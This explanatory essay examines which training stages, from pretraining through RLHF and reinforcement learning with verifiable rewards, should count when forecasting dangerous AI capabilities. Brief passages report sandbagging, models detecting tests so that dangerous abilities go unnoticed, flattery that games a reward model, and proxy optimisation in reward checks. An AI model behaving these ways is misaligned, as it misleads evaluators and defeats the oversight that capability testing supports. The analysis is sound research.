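# Which training stages count as capability-relevant in forecasting dangerous AI abilities

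## How a language model is trained, stage by stage

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of that text. Chatbots run on these models, as do software agents that write code or search the web for a user. Developers train a model in stages, first having it predict a huge amount of existing text, then training it on example answers, human preferences and tasks whose results a program can check. Researchers, companies and governments want to predict when models will have dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. These forecasts typically extend a trend in, for example, computing power or test scores, but the training stages do not all follow the same trend, so a forecaster has to decide which stages to count.

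### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. English splits mostly into whole words, other languages less so. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a 12-word German title by Einstein that splits into 27 tokens. In the book's illustration of next-token prediction, the context is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. If the program picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. A model that produces text one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it, is called autoregressive.

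Underneath lies an identity from probability theory. The probability of a whole text x, made up of the tokens x₁ to x_T, equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This factorisation is exact and requires no assumptions about language, because any probability distribution over texts can be written this way. A network that supplies the terms on the right therefore assigns a probability to every possible text. In the example, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

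Training needs a single number for how badly the model predicts, and developers use the cross-entropy loss. At each position this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a text is the average over its positions:

L = −(1/T) ∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose the true continuation is "all the fish", and the model gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.44, 0.77 and 0.50. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.82, 0.26 and 0.69, and their average is 0.59. If a weaker model gave the first two tokens the same probabilities but "fish" only 0.10, its third term would be 2.30 and its average 1.13, so one low probability nearly doubles the loss. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.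 Here it is 1.8 for the better model and 3.1 for the weaker one.

After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model always receives the true preceding text during this training, even where its own guess was wrong, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

A model has to learn more than grammar to predict text well. It needs some arithmetic to put a high probability on the last token of "The square root of 4 is 2", and it needs to have stored a fact about Virginia Woolf to complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the answer.

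### The stages in their usual order

The leading companies publish little about how they train their models. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a better guide because its makers released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights.

Pretraining comes first. The model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code (5.5 trillion for the larger Olmo 3). The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal and will continue any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Lambert illustrates this in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes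 on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Mid-training keeps the next-token loss and changes the data. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, under 2 percent of the pretraining amount, rich in mathematics, code and question answering. They deliberately mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for later stages, and added a short run on long documents so that the model could handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. The result is still a predictor of text, with more practice at the tasks on which post-training will build. (The Olmo team gives the name "base" to this version, an early sign that the borders between stages are less tidy than a list suggests.)

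Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training. People or other models write prompts paired with good responses, and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, now computed on the response. The resulting model follows instructions and keeps to a question-and-answer format. SFT uses much less data than pretraining, but the amount has grown. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts it at about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and about a million for Tülu 3 two years later.

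Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the response that a person, or now often another model, preferred. In its classic form, developers train a second network to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly without moving too far from the original model's. This usually makes the assistant more helpful and agreeable, but the score only approximates what people want, and a model can learn to raise it with long-winded or flattering answers. Olmo 3 was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler related method that uses the comparisons directly, without a separate scoring network.

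Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the judge of preferences with a program. The model attempts problems, the program checks whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This stage produces reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024), which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, warns that if the program checks a proxy for the goal, the model will optimise the proxy.

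The order of the stages is a convention, and it keeps changing. The January 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin listed three stages of training, and the August draft added RLVR as a fourth. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT. It then used output from that model to start the training of R1, which alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that in several 2026 recipes, developers train separate specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then train one final model to reproduce all their skills.

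The share of effort spent on post-training has kept growing. The first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to train, with 47 days spent on pretraining and mid-training and nine on post-training. The team then continued the best reinforcement learning run for another three weeks, and the model's scores were still rising at the end. By Lambert's figures, the whole run used 224 processors for 28 days, or about 15 percent of the processor time used for pretraining.

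At the largest companies, post-training now seems to use more computing than pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) includes an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Pretraining falls from 67 percent at the start of 2024 to 7 percent at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5 percent to 55 percent. A company's computing also covers experiments and abandoned runs, so these shares do not describe how any single model was trained, and the amount of pretraining could grow even as its share shrinks. Even so, a forecaster who tracked only pretraining in 2026 would be tracking a small part of these companies' computing.

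The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that recent improvements in AI capabilities have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, although larger pretraining runs continue to help.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Two models may have the same knowledge of chemistry, but one may explain it to anyone who asks while the other declines. They have the same capability but different tendencies, which the technical literature calls propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them.

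*PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' readiness to act unsafely with their ratings on LMArena, a public ranking of general ability, and found little connection, so neither can be inferred from the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated near the top and was among the models most ready to act unsafely, while Claude 4 Sonnet also rated high but was much less ready to do so.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It is unclear what trying means for a text predictor. A base model that responds to an exam question by writing three more exam questions is continuing the document, so it has not tried and failed to answer. The requirement of reliability can also exclude abilities that matter for security. A model that finds a working attack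 on a computer system once in a hundred attempts lacks the capability by this definition, yet an attacker who can test each attempt may need only one success.

A forecast of danger concerns what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, because a user can find wording that gets past a refusal, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusal away. Evaluators, however, can only observe the model's behaviour, which depends on both its ability and its tendencies. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean that it could not do the task, declined, misread the format, or performed below its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging.

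*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that current tests cannot in general rule out a harmful capability. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. SFT and RLHF are designed to change a model's tendencies, so a higher score after those stages may only mean that the model has become more willing to show abilities it already had.

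### Dangerous capabilities and the trend behind a forecast

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone used it for that purpose or the model itself misdirected it. The *Singapore Consensus* lists knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, psychological manipulation, AI research, and the ability to act autonomously. This list alone does not determine which models are dangerous. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing such abilities, argues that the term needs a threat model, which is an account of who would do what with the ability.

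The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test of 22 percent for human experts and about 26 percent, plus or minus 8 points, for Qwen3-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Whether that is alarming depends on whether the user is a novice or a trained virologist, who gains little from the model, and on how much of the remaining work happens at a laboratory bench.

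Suppose a forecaster plots the virology scores of successive models against the computing power used to train them, draws a line through the points and reads off the year in which it crosses some level of concern. Every model on the plot went through pretraining and some mixture of the other stages, so how to read the trend depends on which stages produce the abilities. If pretraining supplies them and the later stages only bring them out, the forecaster can track pretraining and add a roughly known amount for the rest. If reinforcement learning makes new abilities possible, a developer could pass the level of concern without pretraining a larger model, and a forecaster who tracked only pretraining compute would have no warning.

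Test scores can be much higher after post-training. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Olmo 3.1 Think, the reasoning model trained from it, scored 96.2 percent. The 52-point gap does not isolate what training added, because the two tests present the problems differently and the reasoning model writes at length before it answers. Lambert holds that the base model sets a ceiling which post-training works to reach, but in the same lecture leaves open whether larger reinforcement learning runs draw more out of the base model or teach it new abilities. The Olmo scores are consistent with either explanation.

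## What "autoregressive" can mean, and how the meaning changes a forecast

Technically, an autoregressive model is one that produces text one token at a time. Forecasters have also used the word for models trained only to predict text, and for models that owe most of their ability to that training. A prediction that the first dangerous AI will be autoregressive can therefore be true under one of these meanings and false under another.

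### Three senses of the word

A model still generates text one token at a time after reinforcement learning, whether RLHF or RLVR, but the meaning of its probabilities changes. When a base model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, the number is an estimate of how often "all" follows the preceding words in the kind of text the model learned from. After reinforcement learning, the number also reflects how well responses that began that way scored in training.

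The second sense concerns the training objective. In pretraining, the model lowers its average error on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning it writes its own response y to a prompt x, receives a reward R(x, y), and learns to raise the reward it can expect:

J = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from the model's own distribution p(y | x)

The reinforcement learning objective contains no reference text to imitate. Its reward covers the whole response, so training can reinforce an early token for what it leads to later. If "autoregressive" means trained only with next-token loss, a model still qualifies after pretraining and SFT, but not after RLHF or RLVR. DPO involves no reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but its loss compares two responses, so a model trained with it meets the condition "no reinforcement learning" but not "next-token loss only".

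In the third sense, a model is autoregressive if next-token training contributed more to it than later training did. This is a matter of degree, and the answer depends on how one measures contribution. Olmo 3.1 Think's long reinforcement learning run used far less processor time than pretraining, so pretraining contributed more by computing power. But the finished model's MATH score was more than double the base model's, so later training contributed more by that measure, though the two scores are not strictly comparable. Considering what each stage would have achieved alone doesn't settle the question either, because a network with no pretraining would produce almost nothing worth rewarding, so the later gains depend on both stages.

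### An exchange on LessWrong in 2024

In March 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that autoregressive large language models (LLMs) would not lead to superhuman intelligence. Joel Burget's *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* (2024) collects the main passages. One of LeCun's arguments is about generation. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays reasonable is then

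(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a one in a thousand chance of being an error, the chance of an error-free output is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption", and it fails if a model can correct a mistake a few lines later.

LeCun's other main argument is about training data. He estimates that a large training set holds about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, while about 10¹⁵ bytes reach a child's visual cortex in the first four years of life. Burget found the arithmetic about right but suspected that the useful information in the visual data is orders of magnitude less than 10¹⁵ bytes.

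The argument about accumulating errors applies to any model that writes token by token, however much reinforcement learning it has had. The argument about text might not apply after reinforcement learning, because that training can place a model in a simulated environment, and LeCun allowed that a model could get its grounding in reality from one.

Burget posted the highlights on March 13, 2024, on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. In the closing summary, Burget listed doubt about autoregressive LLMs as one of the main ways LeCun differs from the typical LessWrong commenter. A reader asked whether the typical commenter really believed that such models would reach superintelligence. The user habryka answered that almost everyone there expected dangerous capabilities to come from autoregressive LLMs plus something else, "at the very least RLHF".

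Another commenter disagreed, putting the chance that "pure" autoregressive LLMs would be the first AI with dangerous capabilities at around 30 percent. The commenter used "pure" to mean that the models' capabilities did not depend heavily on a large amount of reinforcement learning. habryka replied that models with the RLHF of the time already did not count as pure, since RLHF played an important role and would probably still do so to some extent when models first became dangerous. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

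They also used different thresholds for "dangerous". habryka kept to the original question, which was about superintelligence. The other forecaster's 30 percent estimate was for any AI that could massively speed up AI research, which is a lower bar. That forecaster had added in parentheses that wildly superhuman AI would probably need something more than autoregressive LLMs, at least to be built efficiently, and habryka admitted skipping that remark.

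So the two had disagreed about words, and neither had to change their view of how AI would develop. The apparent agreement between habryka and LeCun is also partly verbal. Both expected that autoregressive models would not be enough, but habryka didn't count a chatbot with ordinary RLHF as autoregressive, while LeCun considered it a central example of the kind of system that would fail.

### How the probability moves

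The three senses form a nested set. A model trained only on the next-token loss is one in which reinforcement learning did little of the work, and an LLM of that kind also generates text token by token. (This leaves aside training text written by other models, which causes trouble further on.) For any fixed level of danger, the probabilities that the first dangerous AI fits each description must therefore come in this order:

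P(next-token loss only) ≤ P(reinforcement learning did little) ≤ P(token-by-token generation)

Suppose a forecaster in early 2024 gave an 80 percent chance that the first AI to speed up AI research massively would write token by token, a 30 percent chance that it would do so and reinforcement learning would have contributed little, and a 1 percent chance that it would do so and its developer would have used only the next-token loss. Each figure is the chance that an autoregressive model comes first, under a different sense of "autoregressive". Only the 30 percent comes from the LessWrong exchange, and it was a quick personal estimate. The example shows that people with the same view of the future can give answers that look like a deep disagreement.

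The forecast also depends on the level of danger it targets. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares several possible target events. One is high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to the post, this will come after the developments that deserve attention. Another is the point at which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much, which may happen gradually and so have no clear date. An earlier target leaves developers less time to replace or supplement next-token training, so a "pure" model is more likely at the point of massive acceleration of AI research than at superintelligence.

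Timing has a similar effect, as the commenter with the 30 percent estimate pointed out. If dangerous AI comes soon, it will probably resemble the models that already exist, and the estimate for pure LLMs goes "way up". An overall 30 percent could come from treating early and late arrival as equally likely, with an estimate of 50 percent if dangerous AI comes early and 10 percent if it comes late. News that shortened the expected timeline would then raise the overall figure even if nobody had learned anything new about training methods.

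An approach that could work also won't necessarily be the first to work. In the LessWrong thread, habryka did not claim to know what autoregressive models would do with 30 more orders of magnitude of computing power. habryka thought it plausible that a large enough one could begin to improve itself, but very unlikely that this would be the fastest route.

Manifold's prediction market question *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* is about possibility. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The discussion covers models that could be trained and run with all the world's computing power. One trader asked whether any training data would be allowed, and another replied that training a model on the thousand shortest ways to create an AGI would not make it one. A forecaster could give this question a high probability and still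 think LLMs are unlikely to be the first systems to reach AGI.

### Three rules and one forecasting question

Suppose a forecasting tournament asks, "Will an autoregressive language model be the first AI system to do a year of a leading laboratory's AI research in one month, without human help?" A system then does this, and a judge has to settle the question. The system might run on model A, which went through pretraining, RLHF, and then a round of RLVR as large as the pretraining. Or it might run on model B, which had only next-token training, but on data that included millions of solutions written by a model like A.

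The judge could classify the model by its training objective, by the effect of reinforcement learning on its abilities, or by how the finished system works.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | What the judge has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | No | Yes | Which losses the developer used |
| Effect | No, if reinforcement learning added much of the ability | Unclear | What the model could do without reinforcement learning |
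| Finished system | Yes | Yes | How the system produces its output |

Under habryka's rule, a model's training objectives determine whether it counts as autoregressive. Applying the rule requires only a truthful description of the training recipe, and a single confirmed use of RLHF is enough to exclude model A. But the rule can be too strict, because an hour of RLHF excludes a model just as a year of RLVR does. It can also be too lenient. Model B's training satisfies the rule, although another model may have found many of model B's methods through reinforcement learning.

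*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from December 2024, classifies training by its effect on capabilities. It accepts RLHF as part of "pure language modeling" so long as it does not "dramatically enhance capabilities". It also accepts software that calls an ordinary LLM many times, with tools or step-by-step reasoning. It opposes "open-ended RL", which rewards a model for solving complex problems. It argues that training a model to imitate people puts little pressure on it to surpass them, while rewarding it for results teaches it to plan ahead and does not limit it to the human level.

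One commenter asked why the same worries did not apply to RLHF, a reasonable question because RLHF also scores whole responses and can therefore reward a token for what follows it. The essayist answered that LLMs are generally believed to learn most of their knowledge in pretraining, and that RLHF mostly encourages them to use it for the user's benefit. If that is right, excluding RLHF is reasonable. But the exclusion assumes that RLHF adds little ability, so a forecaster cannot use it to find out whether later training stages add abilities.

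The judge would also have trouble with the word "dramatically". Someone writing the question could replace it with a test under which the model counts as autoregressive if the version from before reinforcement learning, with the same tools and number of attempts, completes at least half as many of the research tasks. A judge could apply this test to model A, though the choice of half is arbitrary and the developer would have to keep the earlier version and cooperate. The test would not help with model B, which has no earlier version to compare. The same commenter raised this possibility in passing, suggesting that a capable reasoning system would need either some reinforcement learning or pretraining on the output of a system that had it, and doubting that the choice mattered.

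Under the third rule, the judge ignores the training history and looks at how the finished system works. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which traders have given a 44 percent chance, applies this rule to architecture. A model counts as a transformer if attention layers, which let different parts of the input influence one another, do most of its work. This too is a matter of degree, but the judge can look for the answer in the network's design, whereas a model's abilities do not divide between training stages in the same way.

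Even this rule needs care. Traders on the other Manifold question asked whether GPT-4o, which handles images and sound as well as text, counted as an LLM, and whether the question covered only autoregressive transformers or all transformers. If the winning research system consists of 500 copies of a model, a search program and a physics simulator, the question's writer has to specify which part must be autoregressive.

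A thought experiment from the discussion of *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* shows how the rules differ. A large model learns modular addition, such as (6 + 2) mod 5 = 3, by fine-tuning on answers alone. A small model fails to learn this way, so its developer rewards it for chains of reasoning that end in the right answer, until it does as well as the large one. Only the large model is purely autoregressive if judged by its training objective, although both finished systems write token by token and have the same ability.

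The commenter who proposed the example preferred the small model because people can read and check its reasoning. The essayist objected to comparing systems at equal ability, since the priority should be to stay below a dangerous level of ability, and reinforcement learning makes that level easier to pass. The essayist's point matters more for forecasting when danger arrives, because two methods that produce equally capable systems in an example may still first reach a given ability years apart.

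The hypothetical question is easiest to resolve when "autoregressive" is defined by training objective or by finished system, but a forecaster learns least from those versions. Nearly every leading model has had some training beyond next-token prediction and generates text token by token, so the answer is almost certainly no under the first definition and yes under the second. The version defined by effect is the hardest to settle, but it is the one that bears on whether to follow pretraining or reinforcement learning.

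### After the turn to reinforcement learning

The LessWrong exchange took place about six months before OpenAI released o1. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes what changed. OpenAI increased pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, which produced much of its progress. It increased pretraining another tenfold for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired that model. Developers turned to giving pretrained models large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5, with dramatic gains in difficult mathematics and agentic software work.

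These models still write one token at a time, and they reach correct answers after very long chains of reasoning. That would be very unlikely if every error were independent and impossible to correct, so the argument from accumulating errors now looks weak. LeCun also said in 2024 that LLMs "can't really reason", which is no longer an accurate description of what they can do. LeCun has kept the broader view that just scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which LeCun said this, and a separate talk in Paris in which LeCun called for systems that learn models of the world from sensory input.

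"Scaling" has since become as ambiguous as "autoregressive". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted in November 2025 that scaling AI models another hundredfold would make a difference but not transform what they can do (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). Whether a later model counts against this prediction depends on whether scaling includes reinforcement learning. Traders on Manifold had the same problem when discussing a November 2024 Reuters report that AI methods were hitting limits. One objected that the claim was about a plateau in pretraining, not in LLMs.

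The question is now nearly settled in habryka's sense of "autoregressive", because the strongest models receive heavy reinforcement learning as well as RLHF. The other commenter's 30 percent estimate is harder to score because it allowed for a large amount of reinforcement learning, provided that this added little to the models' capabilities. Checking that condition requires knowing what the same models could have done without reinforcement learning.

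## What supervised fine-tuning and human feedback change

OpenAI tested some of its early chatbot models with and without human feedback and published the results. Human feedback made the models far more useful to ordinary customers but hardly changed their average exam score. The mathematics of RLHF helps explain how both can be true. It also shows how an ability can seem to appear suddenly when the model already had it but rarely showed it.

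### From demonstrations to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgement.

In the first step, SFT, contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained on them with the next-token loss. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that the loss is the same whether the responses come from a person, a stronger model or a search program. SFT on the contractors' responses probably taught GPT-3 little more than a style of answering, but training on a stronger model's solutions could teach methods that the base model would almost never have produced.

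In the second step, the contractors compared responses instead of writing them. Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a separate network, the reward model, to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns two scores into the chance that one item beats the other:

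P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the contractor did prefer y₁, the loss on that pair is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If the reward model scores y₁ one point higher than y₂, it gives y₁ a 73 percent chance of winning, and its loss is 0.31 if the contractor agrees and 1.31 if the contractor prefers y₂. Adding five points to every score wouldn't change the loss, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer the response to others, not that it is correct. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons. A contractor who can't tell a sound proof from a plausible wrong one can't reward the sound one, which limits how much difficult reasoning this kind of feedback can teach.

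The third step is the reinforcement learning, in which the reward model's score serves as the reward. If nothing held the language model back, it could drift towards strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model is only reliable on the kind of text it has learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model p₀. The new model q should maximise

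E[R(x, y)] − β KL(q ‖ p₀), with y drawn from q(y | x)

Here R is the reward model's score, and KL(q ‖ p₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as q moves away from p₀. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Li and Liu use the base model as p₀. OpenAI used GPT-3 after SFT, though Ouyang and colleagues report similar results with GPT-3 itself as the reference.

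### How far a reward can move a model

This objective has an exact solution:

q⋆(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best possible q, solve the formula for R and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(q ‖ q⋆)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when q equals q⋆.

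So ideal RLHF takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the reward. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

q⋆(a) / q⋆(b) = (p₀(a) / p₀(b)) × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

Suppose the base model gives a good answer with probability 0.001 and a particular bad one with probability 0.5, so the odds of the good answer over the bad one are 1 to 500. The reward model scores the good answer one point higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes them about 44 to 1. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by e², or about 7.4, which makes them about 1 to 68. The two answers are equally likely at a β of about 0.16. Someone who checked only the model's most likely answer would see a failure just above that value and a success just below it, even though the training was nearly the same.

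If every other answer earns the same reward as the bad one, the model trained with β = 0.1 gives the good answer about 96 percent of the time. But a user who sampled the base model a thousand times would already have had a 63 percent chance of getting the good answer at least once.

An answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion remains unlikely after the same training. With β = 0.1, its odds against the bad answer are still about 1 to 23,000, and the two would become equally likely only if β fell to about 0.05. An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Exact zeros are rare because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so Li and Liu instead ask what a model can produce within a realistic budget, its "accessible support".

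The formula also describes ideal training, in which every possible response counts, but a real run can reward only the responses the model writes. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts. In a run of that size, an answer that comes up once in a thousand attempts has a fair chance of appearing, but one that comes up once in a billion will almost certainly never be rewarded.

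### What InstructGPT's users preferred

Contractors compared the models' responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers. They preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the original GPT-3 in 85 ± 3 percent of comparisons. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to contain more knowledge than a model over a hundred times its size, so these preferences must mostly reflect something other than knowledge.

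Part of the difference was that GPT-3 often continued the text of a request instead of answering it. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT about the purpose of a list in a short piece of code. The GPT-3 response printed in the paper is a set of four multiple-choice options, as though the question came from an exam. InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of its attempts, so it had the ability, but a customer could not rely on seeing it.

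A better prompt narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt prefix that would make GPT-3 behave like an assistant. When GPT-3 was given the best prefix they found, contractors preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time, down from 85 percent. A search longer than two hours might have narrowed the gap further.

Fine-tuning and human feedback reduced fabrication as well as improving manners. When a task required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of responses, against 41 percent for GPT-3. But the first RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team called this decline an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning, though the final model still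 trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests.

The SFT and reinforcement learning used to make InstructGPT together took less than 2 percent as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), SFT took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF improved helpfulness more than making the model a hundred times larger did. A forecaster would be wrong to read this as a hundredfold increase in capability. The improvement does matter for misuse, because a model that follows instructions also follows harmful ones. When told to produce toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did.

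### GPT-4 before and after human feedback

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tests ability more directly by comparing the GPT-4 base model with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The prompts included worked answers to similar questions, so the base model had examples of the kind of response the exam required. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model 74.0 percent.

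Some individual exam scores changed much more than the averages, in both directions. The RLHF model scored higher on 13 exams and lower on 15. It gained 13 points in AP Chemistry, an American exam for advanced school students, and lost 13 in AP Microeconomics. Most of these differences are probably noise. On AMC 12, a school mathematics competition, a rise from 20 to 32 percent amounts to three more correct answers out of 25. The lack of an overall trend is good evidence that RLHF, as OpenAI practised it in early 2023, did little to change the abilities such exams measure.

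Multiple-choice exams measure only some abilities, though. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for essays and other free responses because it expected its method of collecting them to favour the instruction-following model. The exams also don't test whether a model can carry out long tasks, which many of the worst dangers would involve.

RLHF did change how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. The base model was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, so answers it gave a probability of 70 percent were right about 70 percent of the time. After post-training, the match was much worse. The formula for the optimum shows one way this can happen. If a calibrated model favours answer A over answer B by 2 to 1, A should be right two times in three. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 in favour of A raises the odds to 5.4 to 1, or 84 percent confidence, although the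 model has learned nothing new about the question.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but RLHF improved its score greatly. A base model predicts what people write, and people often write that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. RLHF may have taught GPT-4 to prefer true answers to familiar ones, in which case the higher score reflects a change in which answers it tends to give. But OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data included the test's questions, so some of the gain could come from GPT-4 having seen them in training.

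### The claim that alignment is superficial

Two months after that report, researchers at Meta and several universities proposed a general explanation in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Under their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment (here, turning a base model into an assistant) then teaches the model which style and format to use with people.

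If that is right, a small number of fine-tuning examples should be enough. The team fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. They selected most of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote 200 themselves. People compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. The raters judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 percent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

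These results are impressive for 1,000 examples, but they do not establish the hypothesis. The 43 percent includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4 in the other 57 percent. The prompts leaned towards advice, explanation and creative writing, where style counts for a lot. Tests of hard mathematics or programming, which matter more to a forecast of dangerous abilities, might have given a different result.

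Prediction error, measured as loss or perplexity, may be a good guide to a base model but a poor one to the assistant made from it. In the same experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's perplexity on unseen answers did not track the quality of its responses, so they chose the best version by hand. OpenAI had seen something similar with InstructGPT, whose loss on unseen demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data, while people's ratings continued to improve.

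Later researchers have tried to give "superficial" an exact meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information someone must add to a model before it reaches a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

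The program might be a prompt with some examples, a small training set with the code to train on it, or a small set of extra weights. If a short program is enough for a high score, the model already contained most of what the task needs. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers tried many and recorded the best.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without help. A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model to 72.2 percent. A program that size seems too small to teach a model arithmetic, so nearly all of that ability must have come from pretraining.

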